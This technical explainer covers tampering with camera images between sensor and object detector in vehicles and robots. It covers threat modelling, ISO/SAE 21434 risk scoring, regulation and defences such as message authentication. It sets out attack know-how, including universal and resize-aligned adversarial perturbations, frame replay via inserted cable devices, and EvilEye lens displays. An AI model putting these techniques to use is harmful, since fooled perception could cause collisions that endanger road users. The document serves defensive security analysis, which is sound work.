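# Adversarial Tampering Between Camera and Object Detector in Robots and Vehicles: Threats, Evidence and Protection

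## How a camera image reaches an object detector

Robots and vehicles largely rely on cameras and object detectors to find the things around them. An object detector is a neural network that identifies and locates the objects in an image. Images travel from the camera to the detector through a chain of chips, cables and programs. An attacker who can reach that chain can change image data after the sensor captures it and before the detector receives it, without altering the scene or breaking into the detector's own software. This is an interposition attack, and the place where the change enters is the injection point.

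Warehouse robots, drones and cars are wired differently, but the processing stages come in much the same order. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, divides the sequence into the physical world, a sensor layer, a data preparation layer and an application layer. The division is conceptual, and a single chip may do the work of two layers.

### From light to a raw image

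Light passes through the lens and falls on a grid of photosensitive elements. These measure brightness but not colour, so manufacturers put a mosaic of colour filters over the grid. The most common mosaic is the Bayer pattern, in which every 2 × 2 block of pixels has one red, one blue and two green filters. Some automotive sensors use clear filters in place of certain colours.

A readout circuit then turns the measured charge into numbers, one line at a time in many sensors. The sensor chip may also repair defective pixels, crop the picture, or merge several exposures to cope with bright sun and deep shadow. The result is a raw image, usually with one colour value per pixel. To send the image, the sensor serialises it, or turns it into a stream of bits.

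### Over the link

That stream usually follows CSI-2, an interface specification from the MIPI Alliance, an industry body for wired links between electronic components. CSI-2 dates from 2005, and MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2* lists drones, industrial systems and cars among its uses. Its usual electrical layers cover only short distances, which is enough when the camera sits next to the processor.

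In a car, the camera and the processor may be metres apart, so a SerDes link carries the image between them. A serialiser chip near the sensor repackages the CSI-2 stream for a long cable, and a deserialiser chip at the far end unpacks it. *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021) describes coaxial cable with SerDes as the more common choice in vehicles because of its bandwidth. Most of these links have been proprietary, but MIPI has its own standard, A-PHY, which reaches up to 15 metres. Version 2.0 has a top speed of 32 gigabits per second over one cable, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI A-PHY*. The same cable carries control signals in both directions and can also power the camera. A-PHY is still new in production cars. The first mass-produced car to use it was the Lynk & Co 06, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI A-PHY Reaches Milestone of First SerDes Standard to Enter Mass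 Production* (2025).

Other systems send images over Ethernet or USB. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (Peri and Wool, 2024) studies a Kia Niro whose front camera sends uncompressed raw frames through an Ethernet switch to a central computer. The camera uses GigE Vision, a standard protocol for Ethernet cameras. A switch affects security because other devices share the network with the camera, whereas a SerDes cable normally has one device at each end. USB cameras are common on small robots. Many of them process the image inside the housing and send a finished colour picture, often compressed, over the cable. The categories are starting to merge. MIPI Alliance's *Current Specifications* includes two documents from early 2026 for carrying CSI-2 over IEEE 1722, an Ethernet transport for audio and video, and over eUSB2V2, a form of USB for links inside a device.

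### Inside the computer

A raw image looks like a dim green checkerboard, and most detectors cannot use it directly. The image signal processor (ISP), which can be hardware or software, turns it into an ordinary colour image. *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes the usual order of steps. The ISP subtracts the signal the sensor produces in total darkness, then fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing). It then reduces noise, corrects the white balance, compresses the brightness range, sharpens edges and rounds the result to 8 bits per colour. Each step also alters anything someone has added to the raw image. Some researchers skip this stage and train detectors on raw images, as *ILLRAW* (2026) notes.

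Next, the ISP or a program shrinks or crops the picture to the detector's input size, and the detector produces a list of objects. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, so that a pedestrian keeps one identity and their speed can be estimated. A planner uses the tracks to choose a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, braking or motor commands. These programs run without waiting for one another. In the example drone in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), the detector and tracker run at about 30 cycles per second, the planner at about 10 and the flight controller at about 200, each using the newest data available. On many robots, the programs exchange messages through a software framework called the Robot Operating System (ROS).

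Software on the computer measures image brightness and sends new exposure and gain settings back to the sensor, so a change to the images can affect how the camera takes the next ones.

The table lists the points where data passes from one component to another.

| Hand-over | What crosses | Kind of boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to serialiser | Raw image in CSI-2 packets | Chip to chip, on a board or short flat cable |
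| Serialiser to deserialiser | The same image in the SerDes format | Connector, long cable, connector |
| Deserialiser to main processor | Raw image in CSI-2 packets | Chip to chip |
| Camera to computer by Ethernet or USB, in place of the three rows above | Raw or colour image in packets | Connectors, cable, any switch or hub, driver software |
| ISP to memory | Colour image | Hardware to software |
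| Memory to detector | Resized image | Program to program, often also processor to accelerator chip |
| Detector to tracker and planner | Boxes, classes and confidence scores | Program to program, sometimes computer to computer |

Every row except the last carries image data, so each of those rows is a possible injection point. Some products may have fewer. For example, building an A-PHY interface into both the sensor and the processor removes the separate serialiser and deserialiser chips, along with two of the hand-overs.

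### How much data this is

The camera on Peri and Wool's car produces images of 1936 × 1216 pixels, with one byte per pixel. One frame is therefore

1936 × 1216 × 1 byte = 2,354,176 bytes, or about 2.35 MB.

At 20 frames per second, the rate in Peri and Wool's calculations, one camera sends about 47 MB (377 megabits) of raw data per second. Each frame fills about 263 Ethernet packets of 9,000 bytes, so the receiver handles more than 5,000 packets per second from that camera. Eight such cameras would send 377 MB of raw data per second. After the ISP, each pixel takes three bytes, so a colour frame is 7.1 MB and one camera's stream is 141 MB per second.

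At these data rates, protecting the frames takes considerable computation. To encrypt a frame or compute a cryptographic tag over all of it, the sender must run every byte through a cipher, and the receiver must do the same, with a new frame arriving every 50 milliseconds. A large processor with built-in cipher instructions can do this easily, but a small image sensor in a sealed housing has far less spare circuitry and little means of shedding heat. For this reason, MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*, a specification that includes security functions for CSI-2, offers a choice of protection levels. Inspecting frames also takes computation. A program that compares each raw frame with the previous one must read 94 MB per second on a computer that also runs the detector.

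### What the detector reports

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score, which Gammelli and colleagues write as a triple (b, c, s). The box b = (x, y, w, h) gives the position, width and height of a rectangle in the image, c is a class from a fixed list such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and s is a number from 0 to 1. The software downstream usually ignores any object whose score is below some threshold, even if only slightly.

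Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for one object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The procedure keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. For example, two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 10 pixels, share 9,000 pixels and together cover 11,000, so their IoU is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.7, the procedure deletes the box with the lower score.

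YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors that finds all objects in a single pass through the network, long depended on non-maximum suppression. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with two outputs. The default output gives at most 300 detections of six numbers each and does not need this step. The other gives 8,400 candidate boxes and does. In both cases, the planner receives a short list of detections instead of the 2.35 million values of the original frame. If the detector misses an object, the planner receives the same list as if the object were not there.

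Researchers score detectors by mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. To compute mAP, researchers match the predicted boxes to hand-drawn ones by IoU and rank the predictions by confidence (*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, 2025). As they include lower-ranked predictions, recall rises and precision tends to fall. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is the mAP. The usual version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so the score depends on how tightly the boxes fit as well as on correct labels (*HybriDLA*, 2025). The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 out of 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

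mAP is only a rough measure of an attack's effect on security because it averages over thousands of objects in unrelated pictures, while a vehicle's safety can depend on detecting one stop sign over two or three seconds. A large fall in mAP shows that an attack disturbs the detector, but an attack that barely lowers mAP can still be dangerous.

### Perturbations, goals and knowledge

An attacker can replace a whole image or paste something into it. A subtler method is an adversarial perturbation, a change to pixel values computed to make a neural network give a wrong output. If x is the original image and δ the change, the network receives

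x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The bound ε keeps the change small. With 8-bit values, which run from 0 to 255, ε = 8 lets each value move by about 3 per cent of the range, which a person may not notice. Within that limit, the attacker looks for the δ that increases the network's error most. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also mentions the ℓ₂ norm, which measures the overall size of the change, and the ℓ₀ norm, which counts how many values changed. Researchers use the bound by convention, but the cable does not enforce it, and an attacker who does not expect a human to look at the images can ignore it.

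Computing a new δ for every image takes time, and a camera running at 20 frames per second leaves only 50 milliseconds for each. An attacker can instead use a universal perturbation, a single δ that works on many different images. The attacker computes it in advance by optimising over a sample of typical images, then only has to add it to each frame during the attack. NIST notes that universal perturbations also transfer to some extent between networks of different designs.

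An attacker may want the detector to miss real objects (a vanishing attack) or to report objects that are not there (a fabrication attack). *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a study of traffic light detectors, adds mislabelling, where the bounding box stays but the class changes, for example from red light to green. A vanished pedestrian can lead to a collision, and a fabricated one to an emergency stop in fast traffic.

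How well an attacker can compute δ depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they know the model's internals, including its weights, and can calculate directly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, they can only observe outputs. They may send in many trial images and watch how the outputs change, or build a substitute model, attack that, and hope that the result transfers to the real one. In a gray-box attack, they have partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. White-box knowledge is a realistic assumption for many robots. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLO26, publishes the code and the trained models, so anyone who learns that a robot runs an unmodified copy can download its detector.

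### Checksums, tags and freshness

A receiver can detect changes to a frame using check data sent with the image, such as a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). To compute a CRC, the sender treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed value using arithmetic without carries, and appends the remainder. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. A 32-bit CRC misses only about one in four billion cases of random corruption. MIPI Alliance (2025) lists one among A-PHY's provisions for functional safety, which concerns faults rather than attacks. The calculation uses no secret, so anyone who changes the image can also attach a correct new CRC.

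A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key to detect tampering. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the data, and a receiver with the same key recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. An attacker without the key can only guess the tag, and the chance of guessing a 128-bit tag correctly is 1 in 2¹²⁸. A valid tag shows that the data came from a key holder and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone who intercepts the image can still view it unless it is also encrypted.

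With a MAC alone, an attacker could record frames of an empty road with their tags and replay them a day later, and the tags would still verify. Freshness is the assurance that a frame is current and not a replay. The sender usually provides it by including a counter or timestamp in the data that the MAC covers, and the receiver rejects any frame whose value is too old or no newer than the last. An unprotected counter helps detect lost or repeated frames, but an attacker can write any number into it. The receiver must also check the value. GigE Vision numbers its frames, but according to Peri and Wool, the standard does not require the receiving software to verify that the numbers increase.

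## Deciding who could tamper with the link and how serious it would be

A threat model for a camera link is a written account of the harm that altered images could cause, the people who could alter them, and the steps they would have to take. Each link needs its own because, even in the same car, images from a front camera on a SerDes cable and a cabin camera on Ethernet pass between components at different points, which different people can reach.

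*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) recommends starting a threat model by naming the property that an attacker would violate. For a front camera, one such property could be that the frames reaching the detector match what the sensor captured. Other properties concern the age of the frames, the identity of the camera and the settings it receives. The threat model then describes the damage, such as a car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and finally the attack path, the sequence of steps from first access to that damage. For example, a workshop employee who has the car for a day could fit a device at the camera's connector. Weeks after the car returns to its owner, the device replaces a few seconds of video with footage of an empty road.

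It helps to look for an easier attack path before rating one. In Breier and Hou's terms, one path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. Tape over the lens dominates a device in the cable if the only harm is a blind camera, but not if the harm is a planner wrongly treating the road as clear, because software can recognise a black picture as a fault much more easily than a plausible picture of an empty road.

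### Five kinds of access

The table assumes a link without encryption or message authentication.

| Access | What the attacker can read | What they can replace or add | Can they delay frames? | How long access must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or substituted camera | The whole scene, and the settings sent to the camera | Any part of any frame | Yes | Once, to supply or fit it |
| Device inserted in the cable | Every frame, and often the control signals | Any part of any frame, or old frames | Yes | Once, to fit it; the device then stays |
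| Signal coupled onto the wires | Little or nothing of the picture | Disturbances in parts of a frame | No | Equipment stays beside the cable throughout the attack |
| Position on the vehicle network | Camera packets that the attacker can divert | Whole frames, strips or small patches | Yes | As long as the attacker controls a connected unit |
| Compromised host | Every frame, and often the detector's output | Any pixel in memory | Yes | Until someone removes the malicious software |

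**A malicious or substituted camera** may come from someone who does not want to cause a crash. *Understanding the Need for Cyber-Secure Image Sensors in ADAS* (Rota, 2023) describes a counterfeit sensor that looks identical to the original but performs worse, so automatic braking detects a pedestrian only when they are a few metres away. Rota works for onsemi, which sells sensors with built-in authentication. A deliberately malicious camera is harder to deal with because, if it holds a valid key, it can attach correct authentication tags to false frames.

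**A device inserted in the cable** receives the camera's stream and sends its own version onward. Rota's example is a loop of clear-road images that hides an approaching vehicle. On a SerDes link, a capable device can also detect when the computer changes the exposure and adjust its false frames to match.

**A signal coupled onto the wires** disturbs the bits they carry and leaves the original connection in place. The attacker has to predict what the camera will see and when, but does not have to decode the video.

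An attacker can tamper from **the vehicle network** only if camera traffic crosses a shared network. Peri and Wool assume an attacker who has had no physical access to the car but has taken over another control unit on its Ethernet. In their model, the attacker can copy the previous frame, edit it and insert parts of it into the current one, but cannot capture, edit and forward the current frame in time. The attacker also lacks access to the camera's control channel. Both limits are assumptions and would not apply to a faster or better-placed attacker.

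**A compromised host** is a receiving computer that runs malicious software, which can alter frames after they pass the link's integrity check. The software in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) monitors every frame and, at a suitable moment, shifts the apparent path of one vehicle by changing its pixels. In one example, the victim car collides with an SUV that it perceives as moving out of its lane. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) gives the attacker a separate object detector to find the targets in each frame, so that the attack changes only those regions. An attacker who fully controls the host could send false commands to the brakes instead. Altering images matters more when the malicious software can reach the camera service but not the planner, or when the attacker wants the result to look like a perception error.

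### Who has that access

Breier and Hou score access, with a higher number meaning a harder attack. An owner scores 0, a workshop with the car for hours or days scores 4, and a stranger with minutes or hours scores 10. Someone who buys a second-hand unit of the same type to study at leisure also scores 0 for any secret that all units share.

A supplier can build the change into a camera or its software without access to the finished vehicle. Breier and Hou treat supply-chain tampering as a separate branch of the analysis because the opportunities and the evidence differ. A workshop can plausibly replace a camera, insert a device or load software on the host, since its staff have the tools, the time and a reason to work behind the trim.

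An owner who feeds recorded frames to a driver-monitoring camera to sleep at the wheel endangers everyone nearby. Owners are easy to overlook as attackers because the standard rates harm to road users, and an owner seems to risk only their own car.

The previous user of a shared or hired car fits none of Breier and Hou's profiles. This person has lawful, unsupervised access for hours or days, and a device they leave behind can harm the next user. They probably lack a workshop's tools and must leave no visible trace. A score of 4 seems reasonable where the connector is within reach, and 10 where it is behind bolted panels.

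Peri and Wool describe an attacker who stops a moving car by showing it a false stop sign, in order to steal it or its cargo. They argue that other sensors do not prevent this, because many vehicles react to a confident detection from a single sensor. By the same reasoning, a vanishing attack is harder in a car with radar, since the radar may still detect the obstacle. The damage analysis should therefore treat vanishing and fabrication separately.

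### How the standard rates risk

ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, contains a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The analyst rates the impact of each damage scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and the feasibility of each attack path as very low, low, medium or high. The analyst then combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. When several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the standard's example uses the feasibility rating of the easiest one.

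For safety, impact is severe if injuries are life-threatening or fatal, and moderate if they are light or moderate. The rating depends on the damage, not on how clever the technique is. The same device in the same cable can make the detector misread a speed limit sign or miss a pedestrian, and these deserve different ratings.

The standard does not prescribe a way to rate feasibility, but an annex offers three examples. The simplest looks only at where the attack comes from, and rates a network attack high and a physical one very low. The second uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which multiplies weights for the route of attack, its complexity, the privileges it needs and any action by a user. For a physical attack, the largest possible result is

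8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91,

and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Breier and Hou point out that both methods therefore rate every physical attack very low, whatever the design of the product. Neither can distinguish a camera plug behind a clip-on cover from a link with authentication and a sealed housing.

The third method, attack potential, adds points for five kinds of difficulty.

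| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

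A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

### The survey's lowest rating

Kühr and colleagues used a modified version of this method in their survey of 42 security papers. Only one of the attacks they found targets the connection between the sensor and the processor. Oyama, Yoshida and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Examples created by Fault Injection Attack on Image Sensor Interface* (2023). They superimposed an electrical signal on the link and made a traffic-sign recogniser on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, misread its target sign.

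Kühr and colleagues rated the impact as major and the risk as 1, the lowest value. They gave the attack 8 points for needing several experts, 9 for needing several bespoke pieces of equipment and 10 for needing a range under 0.1 m. These scores total 27 before any points for knowledge, and that is already enough for a rating of very low feasibility.

To combine the two ratings, they number each from 1 to 4. Major impact is 3 and very low feasibility is 1. The largest possible product is 16, so

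3 × 1 / 16 × 5 = 0.94, which rounds to 1.

With medium feasibility, the result would be 3 × 3 / 16 × 5 = 2.8, which rounds to 3. The formula printed in the survey rounds the fraction before multiplying by 5, so it can only produce 1 or 5. Multiplying before rounding reproduces the survey's risk table. That table is slightly more lenient than the standard's example matrix, in which an attack with severe impact and very low feasibility has a risk of 2 instead of 1.

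Three of the survey's choices matter a great deal for a camera link. Kühr and colleagues left out elapsed time, arguing that it means little for attacks that exploit properties of hardware. They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested the attack, although having to get within ten centimetres would seriously hinder a passer-by but not the car's owner. An attack through a compromised computer also receives 10 points, because the attacker must first break in. Finally, they gave 11 points to any attack that needs white-box knowledge. In the standard, those points measure how closely the manufacturer guards the information, but the weights of a published detector are public.

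### Does cheaper equipment change the result?

The survey rates individual papers, but an assessor has to rate a threat scenario by the easiest way to carry it out. Since the survey, Peri and Wool have demonstrated software that inserts false images into an Ethernet camera stream from an ordinary computer. Boards that convert HDMI video into CSI-2 camera data are on general sale. Practising on the CSI-2 interface is also cheap, since Kühr and colleagues' test bench, a Raspberry Pi with a CSI-2 camera, cost about $70.

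The scores below are illustrations, not published ratings. The rows for an inserted device use the values Breier and Hou give for copying a known voltage-glitching attack: up to a week, proficient skill, public knowledge and specialised equipment. Nobody has established that these values hold for a camera cable. The last column uses the survey's risk formula with impact set to major.

| Case | Points | Feasibility | Risk |
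|---|---|---|---|
| Oyama and colleagues' attack, as the survey rates it | 27 or more | Very low | 1 |
| The same attack by the car's owner, with access scored 0 | 17 or more | Medium at best | 3 at most |
| Copied device in the cable, fitted by the owner | 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8 | High | 4 |
| The same device, fitted by a workshop | 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12 | High | 4 |
| The same device, fitted by a stranger | 1 + 3 + 0 + 10 + 4 = 18 | Medium | 3 |
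| Software tool on the network, by an expert, on the survey's scale | 6 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 16 | Medium | 3 |

These ratings depend on the assumptions. An attacker may need a custom board for a proprietary SerDes link. Scoring that board as bespoke adds 3 points to each cable row, which keeps the owner's rating at high but lowers the workshop's to medium and the stranger's to low. A first attacker with no design to copy, who needs expert skill and up to a month, scores 14 with the owner's access (medium), 18 with the workshop's (medium) and 24 with the stranger's (low).

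Cheaper equipment makes other attacks that cause the same harm possible, though it does not make Oyama and colleagues' electrical method easier. A risk rating of 1 is hard to justify for an unprotected link that an owner or workshop can reach, and 3 or 4 is a better starting point. If the damage scenario is a death, the impact is severe, and the same formula gives 4 for medium feasibility and 5 for high. The case for a higher rating is weaker if the only plausible attacker is a stranger and the connector is hard to reach.

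ud din and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems*, identify another gap in the method: the score takes no account of whether anyone would notice the attack. They simulated a lane-keeping system and falsified one number, the car's reported distance from the lane centre. The car drifted 1.25 m from its intended path, with only 0.9 m to the edge of the lane, and spent 9.21 seconds outside. None of seven monitors raised an alarm on more than 2.4 per cent of the samples, when about 1 per cent is normal without an attack. The standard's calculation gave this attack a risk of 5, the same as a crude replay that the best monitor flagged on 79 per cent of samples. ud din and Ahmed propose multiplying by the share of attacked samples that the best monitor misses, which changes the two values to 4.91 and 1.83. The adjustment is not part of the standard, and its result holds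 only for the monitors they tested. For a camera link, it is safer to record detectability beside the risk value, with the test that supports it.

### Threats and requirements for the sensor

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) is working on security requirements that would apply to image sensors across many car and camera models. Ideguchi (2025), in *Overview of security problems for CMOS Image Sensors for Automotive*, lists seven threats:

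- altering image data
- disclosing image data
- making image data unavailable
- manipulating the light that enters the sensor
- altering commands on I2C, the control bus through which a computer configures the sensor
- impersonating the sensor
- altering configuration data, such as exposure and gain

Ideguchi considers three attacks. In the first, someone with physical access installs a device on the signal line, and the attack succeeds because the image data carries no MAC or digital signature. To prevent this, the sensor must support secure communication and the system must enforce its use. Both are needed because an optional security mode does not help if the computer also accepts unprotected frames. In the second, someone replaces the sensor with a counterfeit, so the computer must verify the sensor's identity and obtain proof that it is genuine. In the third, someone aims a bright light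 at the camera. Ideguchi tentatively suggests an availability requirement for this attack, marking it with a question mark.

The requirements take their names from SESIP, a scheme for evaluating the security of connected devices. They are proposals, and Ideguchi leaves open whether the final specification should cover attackers with physical access. If it does not, a certified sensor could still have no protection against a device inserted in the cable, so a buyer should check whether such attackers are covered before relying on a certificate.

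### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. According to Hawkes and Wietfeldt's *Camera Security Framework Addresses Regulatory Requirements* (2024), the regulation was binding in 64 countries by July 2024. It covers road vehicles but not warehouse robots or drones.

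A manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the period until the last vehicle of each type is no longer in use. The system's certificate is valid for at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, apply proportionate protection and test it before approval. The vehicles must also have measures to detect attacks and provide data for investigating them. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report new attacks to the authority and confirm that the protections still work.

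Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider, including man-in-the-middle attacks, replay, unauthorised hardware added to a vehicle and the replacement of sensors. For a man-in-the-middle attack on a communication channel, the listed remedy is for the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. For added hardware, it is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. A device in a camera cable fits both descriptions, and a manufacturer might argue that a sealed housing satisfies the second remedy, but the regulation requires another suitable measure wherever the listed one is not sufficient. The annex covers hired cars only as a privacy risk, because personal data may leak to the next user, so an assessor has to add tampering by a previous user separately.

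Hawkes and Wietfeldt conclude from the regulation that a vehicle should authenticate its image sensors and SerDes chips and protect image data from the sensor to the control unit. They chair the MIPI working group that writes specifications for doing so. The regulation itself does not mention cameras or prescribe a message authentication code for image frames.

The regulation also does not make ISO/SAE 21434 compulsory, although Rota writes that suppliers must comply with it. The regulation cites the standard in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely to the standard. The rules are still changing. In September 2026, a UN working group was reviewing amendments for multi-stage vehicles, which one company builds and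 another completes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amendments matter for cameras that a converter adds to a finished chassis.

### Real incidents

Kühr and colleagues, Ideguchi, Rota, and Hawkes and Wietfeldt describe experiments or hypothetical cases, and none reports a real attack on a camera link. The closest real cases are documented car thefts cited by ud din and Ahmed. Criminals reached a vehicle's internal network through parts accessible from outside and connected inexpensive devices that send false messages on the Controller Area Network (CAN), which carries commands and measurements between control units. The thefts involved no images, but they show that criminals will attach hardware to a car's wiring when they can profit from it.

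The lack of reported cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, since thieves have easier methods and a crash caused by false images brings most criminals no money. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because attacks could go undetected or unpublished. A vehicle that neither authenticates nor records frames may keep no trace of a few seconds of false images, and investigators could mistake the result for an ordinary detector error. The annual reports under Regulation No. 155 go to approval authorities, and the regulation does not require anyone to publish them. An assessor should therefore not lower a feasibility rating merely because no incident is on record.

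## How tampering on the link differs from editing digital inputs and from altering the scene

Most published attacks on object detectors do not tamper with the camera link. Many edit the input tensor, the array of numbers that enters the neural network. Others change the light reaching the lens, using a printed patch, a projector or a transparent display. In an interposition attack on the link, the attacker can set pixel values directly, as in the first kind, but the computer still processes the image afterwards, as in the second. Success rates from either kind of experiment therefore apply only partly to attacks on the link.

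| | Edit to the input tensor | Change on the link | Change to the scene or lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The program that runs the detector, or the files it reads | The camera, cable, network or receiving software | The roadside, an object in view, or the outside of the lens |
| Control over individual pixels | Exact | Exact in the transmitted image, for a device that can decode it | Poor, because printing, lighting and focus alter the pattern |
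| Dependence on distance and angle | None | None for a fixed pattern, but a false object needs the right size and position | Strong for patches, weaker for a display on the lens |
| Processing the change must survive | None | ISP and resizing for a raw image, usually only resizing for a colour image | Lens, sensor noise, exposure, ISP and resizing |
| Time available | Unlimited in most experiments | One frame interval, unless the attacker prepares the change in advance | Days for a patch, seconds for a projector or display |
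| Reversibility | Complete | The attacker can switch it on and off between frames, but a device stays in place | A patch stays until someone removes it, while a projector or display can switch off |
| Traces left | Malicious software or altered files | A device or software, and false frames in any log | An object that passers-by and other cameras can see |

The boundaries are blurry. An attacker who uses malicious software on the host to edit frames after the ISP has nearly the same freedom as one who edits the tensor. An attacker who disturbs the wires electrically has much coarser control than the middle column describes.

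### Patches and displays

A printed patch stays the same while the camera moves. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tested patches on seven objects, including three road signs, with about 300 photographs of each object taken from different positions. Each patch was designed to make an image classifier give one particular wrong label. From less than a metre away and within 15 degrees of head-on, the patches succeeded in 62.6 per cent of photographs. At the same distance but an angle of 45 degrees or more, they succeeded in 0.2 per cent, and beyond 3 metres they succeeded in 20 to 25 per cent. The decline was not steady, as the highest success rate, 66.9 per cent, came at 1 to 3 metres and a steep angle. With only seven objects, one or two may account for much of that figure.

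Yuan and Zhang also tried the usual shortcut of warping a digital copy of the patch and pasting it into the picture. For close, steep views, this predicted a success rate of 59.9 per cent, but the real patches almost never worked.

Patches are improving, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports some that keep their effect after printing and recapture. But even the best patches in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) remained sensitive to lighting and to the subject's pose and position. Part of the difficulty comes from the camera. In tests with three cameras, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that printed colours differed from the digital originals, and that two consecutive pictures of the same scene differed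 because of noise. A device on the link avoids both problems because it prints nothing and makes its change after the sensor has recorded the noise.

The closest optical equivalent to an interposer is EvilEye, a small transparent display in front of the lens. Han, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, built it from a miniature screen and a half-silvered mirror, which mixes light from the screen with light from the scene. A second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS receiver with a map of road signs, detects an approaching sign, and the display then shows a pattern prepared for that type of sign. Because the display moves with the camera, one device can attack every sign on a route.

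The drawback is poor control over pixels. The display is too close to the lens to be in focus, so the pattern blurs, and its colours shift in the captured image. Han and colleagues found that fine pixel-level changes were lost as a result, so they used large coloured dots instead. They trained a neural network on 10,000 examples to predict how the camera would see a given set of dots. Outdoors, the attack made two detectors miss stop signs almost every time at up to 600 lux, roughly a dull afternoon under partial cover. It weakened in brighter light, and in direct sunlight it needed a dark filter over the display. The signs were 3 cm models placed up to 47 cm away, to represent real signs at up to 12 metres.

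A device in the cable works equally well in any light, but an attacker has to reach the wiring to install it. EvilEye requires access only to the outside of the camera, but anyone inspecting the car could see it there.

### What processing does to a small pattern

In a standard digital attack, researchers add a perturbation to a finished colour picture and pass the result to the network. The picture has already gone through demosaicing, noise reduction and compression, and often resizing. On a CSI-2 link, the attacker has to change the image data before the ISP processes it.

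Suppose the attacker adds 8 to one blue pixel in a raw image. The simplest form of demosaicing fills in each missing colour by averaging the nearest pixels that have it, so the blue value rises by 4 in the four adjacent pixels and by 2 in the four diagonal ones. The change now covers a square three pixels wide and is weaker towards the edges. Noise reduction may remove part of it, and later steps may brighten or darken the rest.

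Resizing can weaken a pattern further. Take a program that halves the width and height of a picture by averaging each block of 2 × 2 pixels, and a perturbation that moves every pixel up or down by 8. If two pixels in a block go up and two go down, the change disappears:

(8 + 8 − 8 − 8) / 4 = 0.

If three go one way and one the other, a change of 4 remains, and if all four agree, the full 8 does. With random signs, 6 of the 16 possible blocks give 0, 8 give a change of 4 and 2 give a change of 8. The average size of the change is

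(6 × 0 + 8 × 4 + 2 × 8) / 16 = 3,

so resizing has removed more than half of the pattern. Shrinking a frame from 1,936 pixels wide to about 640, a common input size for detectors, averages roughly nine pixels at a time and leaves only about 2.2.

An attacker who knows about the resizing can avoid this loss. They decide which way each pixel of the small picture should move, and move all four source pixels that way:

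(8 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 4 = 8.

The full change reaches the detector, and no pixel changes by more than 8. However, the attacker has to know exactly where the blocks fall. If the program first crops one row and one column, every block takes one pixel from each of four neighbouring groups. Unless the changes in those groups all have the same sign, they partly cancel again, and with random signs the average size of the change returns to 3.

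Some resizing methods make the attack easier. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one pixel from each block and discards the others, so the attacker needs to change only one pixel in four, or one in nine for the larger reduction. If the attacker can change those pixels by any amount, this allows an image-scaling attack, in which a picture shows one thing at full size and another when shrunk. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) demonstrated this with the default settings of TensorFlow, a popular machine learning framework. The major frameworks rely on a few resizing implementations, such as OpenCV and Pillow, according to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), so an attacker may have few methods to try.

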